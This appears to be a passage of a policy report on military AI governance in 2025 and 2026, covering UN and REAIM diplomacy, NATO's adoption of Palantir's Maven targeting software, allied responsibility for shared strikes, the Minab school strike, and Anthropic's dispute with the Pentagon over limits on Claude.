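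The United States still supports some international work on military AI, and evidently does not regard research and advice as control. In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security, and its head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped to pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies.

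### How the allies voted

The full General Assembly voted on three AI resolutions on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against each resolution and those that abstained on the first two.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | NATO members against or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
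| Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States against; Poland and Turkey abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Britain and France against; others apparently abstained |

On military AI, the United States voted with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, and no ally followed it. Many allies sponsored the text as well as voting for it. At least twenty-nine of the thirty-one other NATO members, all except Hungary and Montenegro, are among the main sponsors listed by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*.

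Israel is the close partner that moved in the same direction as Washington. It abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, while the United States voted in favour, and both voted against in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration probably helps explain the shift, along with geopolitical tension and each government's objections to the wording. Israel was already wary of stigmatizing military AI, so it may have needed little encouragement to vote against.

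Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons held up after the United States turned against it. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 votes in favour in committee, and 164 states later voted for it in the General Assembly. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

On nuclear command, by contrast, Britain and France voted with the United States and Russia against a resolution introduced by Mexico. It demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* calls it a sign of "grave danger" that nuclear-armed states and some of the allies they protect would not support the text.

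Britain and France still appeared to support human control, which they had promised jointly with the United States in 2022. Mexico belongs to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and its resolution tied human control to their elimination, which the nuclear powers were never likely to accept. In 2023, opponents of nuclear weapons had likewise hesitated over the nuclear clause in the American declaration. Both camps appear to accept the rule but refuse to vote for the other's wording of it.

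The disagreement has continued. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York by calling for human control of these weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

The votes are therefore good evidence that allies did not simply copy the American position on military AI in general. But a vote for three days of talks commits a defence ministry to very little, so the votes are weak evidence of how much the allies were prepared to give up.

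### The A Coruña text

The summit in Spain had been due in September 2025 and took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its organizers thought the Seoul Blueprint had said too little about how to put its principles into practice, so they devoted the new document, Pathways to Action, to that question. Some of its recommendations, which REAIM sets out by number, are definite enough for an outsider to check:

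- appointing a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer
- giving operators a structured period of training before they use a system in operations
- tying each system to defined uses for which engineers have tested it
- keeping audit trails, with a way to report incidents and learn from them

One paragraph applies directly to decision-support software like Maven. It says such systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on the operators' training and fatigue. An officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift may approve a list of targets without really judging any of them. None of the earlier declarations addressed this problem so plainly.

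The document's commitments are loose. It "invites" all stakeholders, including companies and universities as well as states, to act "as applicable". Under it, they would "conduct" legal reviews but only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. It contains no deadlines or reporting arrangements. It also recommends technology cooperation without suggesting any conditions for suppliers to attach, so an endorsing state could sell a targeting system to a careless army without departing from the text.

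The A Coruña text kept the Blueprint's reference to human judgment, the term American diplomats prefer, but dropped its reference to human control. It also dropped the clause on nuclear weapons, which Just Security gives as China's main reason for rejecting the Blueprint, even though an independent commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on the subject. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the new text. Its wording had moved towards both countries' positions, so the wording was probably not why the United States stayed out.

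According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the summit left out three of the commission's five main recommendations: the nuclear agreement, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. The summit also ended without naming a host for a fourth summit.

### Who signed and who did not

Eighty-five states attended and thirty-five endorsed the document on the day, whereas about two thirds of those attending at Seoul had endorsed the Blueprint. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe, and doubt about where the relationship was heading, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

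The delegates did not name those countries, and the tension could have influenced governments in at least two ways. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that a government unsure of its standing with Washington finds it difficult to sign a statement that Washington might oppose, which would be a form of dependence. But a government that expects less American help may also want to keep its options open, in case it has to fight with fewer soldiers and rely more on software. RSIS mentions fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland, which is part of the Danish realm, but Denmark still endorsed the document.

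The text itself may have put some governments off. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries move fast. The Netherlands signed, which suggests it did not think this text would constrain it much.

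More states signed later. RSIS counted forty by 26 February, and Spain's Foreign Ministry listed forty-five in July. Twenty-four of the forty-five are in NATO. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which also have defence treaties with the United States, signed too. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against nuclear-armed neighbours at least as much as most European allies do, so dependence alone did not stop a government from signing.

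Eight NATO members are missing, and their earlier choices make the gap more puzzling.

| State | Political Declaration, 2023 | UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | A Coruña, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Launched it | Voted against | No |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Endorsed | Sponsored | No |
| Slovakia, North Macedonia | Endorsed | Sponsored | No |
| Poland | Apparently joined later | Sponsored | No |
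| Montenegro | Endorsed | Not among the main sponsors | No |

The United States sponsored the first draft of the 2024 UN resolution. None of the other seven did, though some may have joined later. By the time the Assembly voted on the resolution's successor in December 2025, six of the seven were sponsoring it and the United States opposed it. For at least two months, the allies that worry most about Russia openly supported a text that Washington had just attacked.

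Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did not sign in A Coruña. All four border Russia, want American troops to stay, and had recently left or were about to leave the landmine ban. They had reason to avoid annoying Washington and to keep their weapons free of new commitments. However, Finland also borders Russia and had left the mine ban less than a month before the summit, yet it signed, as did Norway and Romania. Fear of Russia may have made signing less attractive, but it did not alone determine which countries signed.

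Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia don't border Russia. In Geneva in September 2025, Montenegro and North Macedonia joined forty other states in saying that they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, though the statement left open whether the result should be binding. A government willing to negotiate on autonomous weapons is unlikely to have been put off by a voluntary text that recommends training. New Zealand, which proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026, is not on Spain's list either. Some of these states may be missing only because a small foreign ministry sent nobody with authority to sign.

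Absence from the list is thus weak evidence of a government's views. None of the seven allies seems to have publicly explained its absence, and five of the eventual signatories took more than three weeks to join.

### What a signature shows about conduct

Twenty-four allied governments endorsed the A Coruña text, which the United States had declined to endorse. This rules out the crudest version of the argument from dependence, in which recipients repeat whatever their supplier currently believes. The endorsements are also better evidence than the older American list. A state that endorsed the Political Declaration in 2023 stays on that list by doing nothing, since there are no more meetings to attend, but endorsing the A Coruña text took a new decision that might have annoyed Washington.

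It is less clear whether signing actually annoyed Washington. There is no public report of the United States threatening an ally over the text, withholding software from one, or asking one not to sign. The American delegation in New York had said it welcomed engagement outside the UN. The document did not require signatories to give up any weapons, so a government that expected no penalty lost nothing by signing.

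The signatures also don't show whether states acquired the norm through their alliances or already held it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM process, and Britain and France had their own policies on military AI before A Coruña. All four would probably have supported responsible use whatever the United States did. Stronger evidence would be a state that had no such policy in 2023, learned one through American meetings and software, and kept it after the Americans lost interest. Nobody has yet documented such a case.

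The contrast between the two processes suggests that a norm is more likely to outlast the support of the country that supplied it if other countries run the forum. When the Trump administration lost interest, the Political Declaration's working groups stopped, including the two that other governments led. The REAIM summits continued because Dutch, South Korean and Spanish officials had organized them from the start. The allies kept their stated principles in both cases, but they kept meeting only through REAIM, which did not rely on American staff. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM should now take over some of the training and advice that the American process used to offer smaller states.

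The A Coruña recommendations describe some conduct that researchers can measure. Finland and Estonia are a useful comparison because both face a threat from neighbouring Russia and have similar reasons to adopt military AI quickly, but only Finland signed. If Finland appointed a responsible AI officer over the next few years and required a period of training before soldiers could use a new targeting tool, while Estonia did neither, the text might have had some effect. If both countries took these steps, or neither did, signing probably made little difference. One comparison would not prove much, especially since the Finnish army had a long habit of careful planning before the summit.

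Signatories may also struggle to carry out some of the recommendations alone. Just Security observes that much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. An ally that wants to restrict a system to uses that engineers have tested needs to know which uses those are. When the system is American, that information comes from a company whose largest military customer now asks mainly whether a use is lawful. The ally can write the requirement into its contract or run its own tests, but both take money and lawyers.

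### Geneva in June and November 2026

The UN meeting that the United States had voted against opened in Geneva on 15 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes three days of discussion without agreement on what to do next. Proposals included a legal ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and make civilian deaths more likely. They also largely agreed that states should keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador asked governments to bring follow-up ideas to the General Assembly that autumn.

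The talks on autonomous weapons mattered more, because they could in principle produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. A group of experts had spent three years on possible elements of an agreement, and a review conference had to decide by November 2026 what to do next.

European allies had by then worked out a position between the American one and the campaigners'. In August 2025 eleven NATO members, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, submitted a paper on the human role in using these weapons. Bruun and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. American officials have long made a similar point. The disagreement was over the chair's proposal to require "context-appropriate human control and judgment",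 a phrase most states accepted. The United States said control and judgment were useful guidance for obeying the law, but denied that the law already required them.

Seventeen NATO members joined the September 2025 statement in favour of moving towards negotiations. Britain, Canada, Poland, Turkey and the Baltic states did not. The Netherlands did not join either, but a Dutch diplomat was chairing the talks. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven states that proposed formal negotiations just before the November conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The others were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. NATO members other than the United States were therefore divided among themselves well before the final week.

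The conference ended on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about a hundred countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. Campaigners counted ninety-eight, including states that were only open to negotiating a binding text.

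Because the convention decides by consensus, the outcome mostly reflects what the most reluctant governments would accept and gives little evidence of how hard the allies pressed Washington in private. Jurist reports that the United States argued for voluntary norms during the conference. The United States had held that position for years, but it was easier to defend when American diplomats were also running a voluntary declaration. By November 2026, they had let that process stop and had declined to endorse the newest voluntary text.

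Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both views are reasonable, because the experts may now draft an instrument instead of listing its possible elements, but any one of the 128 parties can still block it in 2028.

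States that want a treaty sooner could move the work to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or negotiate outside the UN, as supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans did. Before the conference, Just Security predicted loud calls for a treaty through the Assembly if the experts did not receive a full mandate to negotiate. It also warned that states would be unlikely to run a second formal process there on military AI in general, so a treaty campaign could push aside the broader subject of targeting software.

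If a treaty were made without the United States, American allies that joined it would be bound by a rule their main supplier rejects. They would have to decide, for example, whether a Belgian officer may pass a target to an American weapon that Belgium could not lawfully use. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions addresses the same question, but the parties still disagree about what it permits. The question would come up far more often with AI, because allied headquarters are already starting to run on the same software.

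## AI systems shared among allies in 2025 and 2026

The software that allied headquarters now share grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video by computer. Google, the first main contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) says the US Army's current contract with Palantir has a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion through 2029. NATO bought its own version in 2025. If shared software spreads habits of restraint or haste, they ought to appear first in the headquarters that use this software.

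### From a satellite image to a proposed target

Maven sits on top of other military systems and takes a target from raw data to a decision in roughly five steps:

1. The software gathers satellite images, radar tracks and situation reports. It connects older command systems and outside applications whose data staff could not previously combine, according to Janes.
2. Image-recognition models search the data and mark whatever looks like a military object.
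3. Analysts compare a mark with other reports and decide whether to propose it as a target.
4. The software recommends a weapon and estimates how much ammunition the strike will need.
5. A person approves or rejects the strike, and the order goes to a unit.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of NATO's transformation command, described much of this chain to Politico and added that the system can reorder the ammunition automatically. Hundreds of analysts used to do this kind of work, according to The Decoder's *Project Maven reaches Europe*. The Russian state newspaper Российская газета reported Vandier's Politico interview in *В НАТО признались, что управляют боевыми операциями с помощью ИИ Palantir* (2026).

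Some of the software's settings work as rules, such as the minimum confidence score at which a model marks an object. In a hypothetical case, images show 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them missile launchers. With a low minimum score, the model marks 90 of the launchers and wrongly marks 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 vehicles. Officers then receive 189 marks, more than half of them wrong. Checking them all would take 63 hours at twenty minutes each, or 63 minutes at twenty seconds each.

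At a higher setting, the model might find 70 launchers and wrongly mark about 20 other vehicles. The officers could check the results carefully in only 30 hours, but twenty more launchers would stay hidden and could fire. Whoever chooses the setting is deciding how much danger to accept for soldiers and for lorry drivers. An allied officer who receives the software with the setting already in place may not know that anyone made this choice.

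### What NATO bought and who runs it

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven AI on 25 March 2025, only six months after the alliance set out its requirements, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), and the contract is not public.

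SHAPE and the command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, received Maven first, and the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to follow in spring 2026. The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June. By July NATO was using it to track Russian troops, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, which relays a report in *The Times*.

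NATO staff operate Maven. Palantir's Louis Mosley told Gray that customers have "full operational control" and decide whether the company's employees take part. But the people in charge of spreading the software are largely American. Two US Army officers lead the eight-person team, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, and they work under an American general, Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR. Even if Washington cannot switch the system off, its officers are well placed to teach allies how to use it.

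Responsibility for the limits is more scattered. Colonel David's team manages permissions, which control who can see and do what. NATO also chooses the AI models, and Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) gives examples from France's Mistral and America's Meta. Officers build their own applications on the platform, and had built just under fifty by the time of David's speech. He expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. An officer who programs a tool to rank targets is also making a decision about restraint, because the officer has to decide which targets rank highest.

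NATO promised that any AI it deployed would follow its six principles and undertook to put them into practice, but there is little public sign of them in Maven. The purchase announcement says commanders can use AI "safely and securely" but does not mention the principles. In August 2025 more than a hundred people attended a training event in Norway, with one course for general users and another for developers. The Joint Warfare Centre's account (2025) quotes officers on speed and efficiency but does not mention the principles or the laws of war. Maven also passed a security accreditation, which only lets it run on a classified network and does not measure its accuracy.

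Press releases omit much, so the principles may well be in the contract or the settings. In *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, spoke of using AI to improve decisions under clear constraints. Those constraints would probably have to differ between headquarters, because there are few civilians in the open Atlantic but thousands in a town where the same model might be used. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025) argues that how to apply the principles depends heavily on context, such as whether a system is used at sea or in space.

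The Netherlands has been more open about its own use of Palantir software. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), sent to parliament in June, lists three safeguards the ministry has introduced to use the technology responsibly. Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and a security clearance may enter the network. All data stay in a Dutch private cloud. The employees take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as usage statistics.

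The Dutch government, which hosted the first REAIM summit, lists three safeguards for the responsible use of targeting software. All three protect Dutch sovereignty from the supplier. None concerns the people a Dutch officer might select as targets, though other Dutch rules presumably do. The government's use of "responsible" here has moved some way from meaning restraint.

### One strike under two national rules

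Oktenli's case involves two allies with different rules on one network. In the more detailed version used here, the cautious ally wants an officer to authorise each attack, while the permissive ally allows attacks inside a cleared area.

- At 06:00 a colonel from the permissive ally clears a hundred square kilometres for three hours. Inside it, the colonel's loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive on it, may attack one type of missile launcher.
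- At 07:40 a drone from the cautious ally films a heavy vehicle under a tarpaulin. The drone is only watching, so its operators see nothing to authorise.
- Four seconds later the shared software labels the vehicle a launcher and sends its position to the nearest weapon, which belongs to the permissive ally.
- Within thirty seconds a munition destroys the vehicle, which turns out to be a mobile crane with two civilians in the cab.

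The cautious ally has now helped carry out an attack that its own rules would have forbidden. Oktenli writes that responsibility could lie with the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensor found the target, or the commander who configured the network, and that nobody has decided in advance which it would be.

States ordinarily answer for their own weapons, so the permissive ally would usually be blamed. But its officers never saw the film, and the colonel may have cleared the area carefully. The cautious ally supplied the picture that led to the mistake, though its drone crew didn't know that filming a crane could get anyone killed. Under international law, a state can be responsible for helping another state act unlawfully, but generally only if it knew the circumstances, and an honest mistake may not be unlawful.

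The commander who configured the network has the least excuse. That commander decided that a model's label could go straight to a weapon, and had days to think about it, unlike anyone involved at 07:40. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper supporting the Canadian-led group on accountability, starts from the Political Declaration's call for commanders to "exercise appropriate care". Commanders can do that most easily when they have time. But a NATO commander acts for thirty-two governments, any of which can say it never agreed to that configuration.

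### Would the strictest rule work?

Under Oktenli's proposal, the software would have applied the cautious ally's rule to the whole chain. An officer would have looked at the film and might have recognised a crane. But if the vehicle were a launcher that drove away after three minutes and the officer needed four, it would escape and could fire again, perhaps at the cautious ally's own troops.

Air defence is harder because a Patriot crew should not have to wait for the slowest government's approval while a ballistic missile falls. Allies would therefore need to declare separate rules for separate tasks. An exception for self-defence seems unavoidable, but it would be easy to abuse because people can describe many strikes as self-defence, much as Colonel Klein's team did at Kunduz.

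National rules also can't always be ranked from loose to strict. One ally may require an officer's approval but allow attacks in towns, while another allows automatic attacks but only in unpopulated areas. The software would have to apply both restrictions, and each new member could further shrink the range of permitted attacks. If each ally would allow 95% of proposed strikes, and their objections were unrelated, only about 60% of strikes would satisfy all of them in a group of ten, and about 19% in a group of thirty-two. In reality the objections would overlap a good deal, so the loss would be smaller, but a permissive government would still notice it.

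Such a government can also easily disconnect the cautious ally's sensors and run the chain without them. The proposal might then spare cautious states complicity but leave them without influence. Even where everyone accepts it, an officer can satisfy a rule requiring approval by clicking after two seconds.

Keeping the log that Oktenli proposes and holding exercises in which allies practise disagreeing both look more useful than defaulting to the strictest rule. Both are cheap, and neither requires a government with looser rules to give up an attack. The log would also give researchers evidence they lack about how allies behave under each other's rules.

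To avoid the danger of deciding too late, Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that allies agree on what would trigger a response and delegate command authority in advance for situations with little time. That could settle who answers for the crane. It could also make the permissive rule normal for everyone, depending on what limits the governments attach.

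### The supplier's own war

The United States used Maven extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. AFCEA cites reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey found the speed worrying and gave a figure of 5,000 targets in ninety-six hours, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), which summarizes a Dutch broadcaster's report.

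That is about one target every seventy seconds, but the pace alone doesn't prove that officers were careless. Checking 5,000 targets for twenty minutes each takes about 1,700 hours. Some fifty officers working eight-hour shifts could do it in four days, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. It is not publicly known whether the United States assigned enough people.

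One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* report of September 2026.

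Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. If a company cannot find out whether its model helped select a school as a target, it can hardly enforce conditions on the model's use.

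Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a model misread an image or an old database listed the building wrongly, or how long anyone reviewed the target before approving the strike. The remedy depends on the answers. A better model would not have corrected an old database, but an officer with a recent photograph and twenty minutes might have. If people ignored warnings, the failure was in what they expected of one another.

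Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that the human check in such systems often exists only in name, because of incentives, automation bias and software whose workings users cannot see. Minab may be an example, but the public evidence is not yet conclusive.

The war gives allies reason to doubt that the supplier still holds the norm it once promoted, but it did not stop them from adopting the software. NATO declared its version fully capable in June, and Poland signed its contract in November. The French and German objections that Gray reports are about relying on an American company during quarrels with Washington. An ally that strongly held a norm of careful targeting would have reason to ask about Minab before buying, and some may have asked in private.

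### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

In the most visible attempt to restrain American military AI in 2026, the company Anthropic insisted during contract talks in February that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare (2026) reported in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* in September that the dispute was in federal court and might still end amicably, and that many federal agencies continued to use Claude.

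In effect, Anthropic tried to impose an end-use condition on its own government, a customer far more powerful than the supplier. A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments answer for how their forces fight, and a commander should not discover during a war that a vendor disapproves. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a maker knows where its product is unreliable, and that any seller may decline a use it thinks unsafe.

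A presidential memorandum of 6 June has since strengthened the administration's position by letting the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. It also imposes limits, banning unlawful surveillance of US citizens and requiring rigorous testing of military AI. But its stated reason for the testing is to protect American "warfighters", and it lets the government decide which limits count.

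Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have changed little about Maven. Maven is a decision-support system, so the company's condition on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected citizens of allies such as Poland and Denmark.

There is no public sign that the dispute interrupted any ally's software. NATO's version can run models from different makers, which gives it some protection if one supplier has a dispute with the US government. In the longer term, the dispute may affect what allies can buy. If American firms learn that setting conditions loses them contracts, they will set fewer conditions, and an ally that wants a limit will have to write it into its own contract and check for itself that the limit is followed.

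### Which nuclear controls could carry over

Supporters of technical safeguards for AI sometimes cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Those locks worked partly because of the nature of the weapons.

| | Nuclear weapon in allied hands | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to control | A bomb in a guarded vault | Copies on many servers |
| How often people use it | Never in war | Every day |
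| Decisions to control | One release order | Possibly thousands of approvals |
| Changes after delivery | Rare, and only by specialists | New models and applications all the time |
| Reliance on the supplier | American custody and codes | Updates, technical help and sometimes remote services |

How often people use the system probably matters most. Requiring a second person's approval adds almost no work when a nuclear weapon may never leave its vault. If a second officer spends five minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, the checks take 83 hours of work daily, and commanders will be tempted to shorten or automate them. But software can apply a limit to every target, which no nuclear lock could do.

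The rule against leaving anyone alone with a nuclear weapon could therefore carry over, if armies pay for enough officers. The practice of reserving a decision for higher authority could carry over too. Maven already controls permissions by identity, so NATO could require a general's approval whenever estimated civilian deaths exceed a set number. Engineers would have to put such limits in the platform itself, because hundreds of people building applications could otherwise work around them, deliberately or not.

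A remote switch held by the supplier would be a poor model. Gray reports that shortly before the Starshield restrictions, Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries, and that Ukrainian and European officials suspected the restrictions were politically motivated. Allies accepted American locks on American bombs because they would otherwise have had no bombs, but they can refuse software, and several have. NATO's principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the user can hold that switch rather than the supplier.

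Two other controls have no close nuclear equivalent. One is an approval that lapses whenever somebody replaces the model, so that the new version has to pass the same tests. The other is monitoring through metadata. Palantir's staff in the Netherlands may see usage statistics but not operational data. If such statistics recorded how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one, allies could compare their officers' habits without revealing the targets. No ally is known to do this, and a government might dislike the results.

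### European systems or a common one

European governments are now deciding whether to keep relying on American software. In its November 2026 brief, ICDS argues that they need to be able to use military AI, including the most advanced models, without the United States. One reason it gives is that Europeans differ from Washington over speed, which they do not treat as an end in itself, and care more about safety, transparency and accountability. A European system would let them choose their own thresholds and inspect how the software works.

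Some European allies have started work on alternatives to Palantir. France tested its Arcadia system in a NATO exercise in 2026. The head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" to give a private company's employees access to the national military database. The Dutch expect the basis of a European system to be working by mid-2028, after which they will phase out Palantir. They are discussing a joint programme with Germany, France, Britain and Norway.

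The case against leaving Palantir is that replacing it would take time and could make it harder for allies to fight together. Vandier says NATO currently has no viable alternative. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) warns that fully independent European infrastructure would be hugely expensive and could take decades, and that separate national strategies could fragment the alliance's networks. Even the Dutch ministry, which wants to leave Palantir, tells parliament that the software gives its forces a clear advantage. An army that gives up this advantage for two years while Russia is at war in Europe exposes itself and its country's civilians to real risk.

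The choice of supplier affects restraint less than either side suggests. European ownership would make it possible to build stricter limits into the software, but someone would still have to demand them. The Dutch ministry's stated requirements for the new system include legal sovereignty, open standards and control of data, but do not mention how officers should check a target. There would also be little outside supervision. The German federal government's *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026) calls human control central, but confirms that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final review of such systems under the laws of war. Separate European and American platforms would still have to exchange targets, so the problem of the crane would remain.

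The Dutch plan offers a rare chance to measure the supplier's influence. From 2028, the same officers, under the same national law, should move from American to European software. If the ministry records how long they spend on each target and how many targets they reject before and after the change, it could find out how much more careful or hasty Maven made them.
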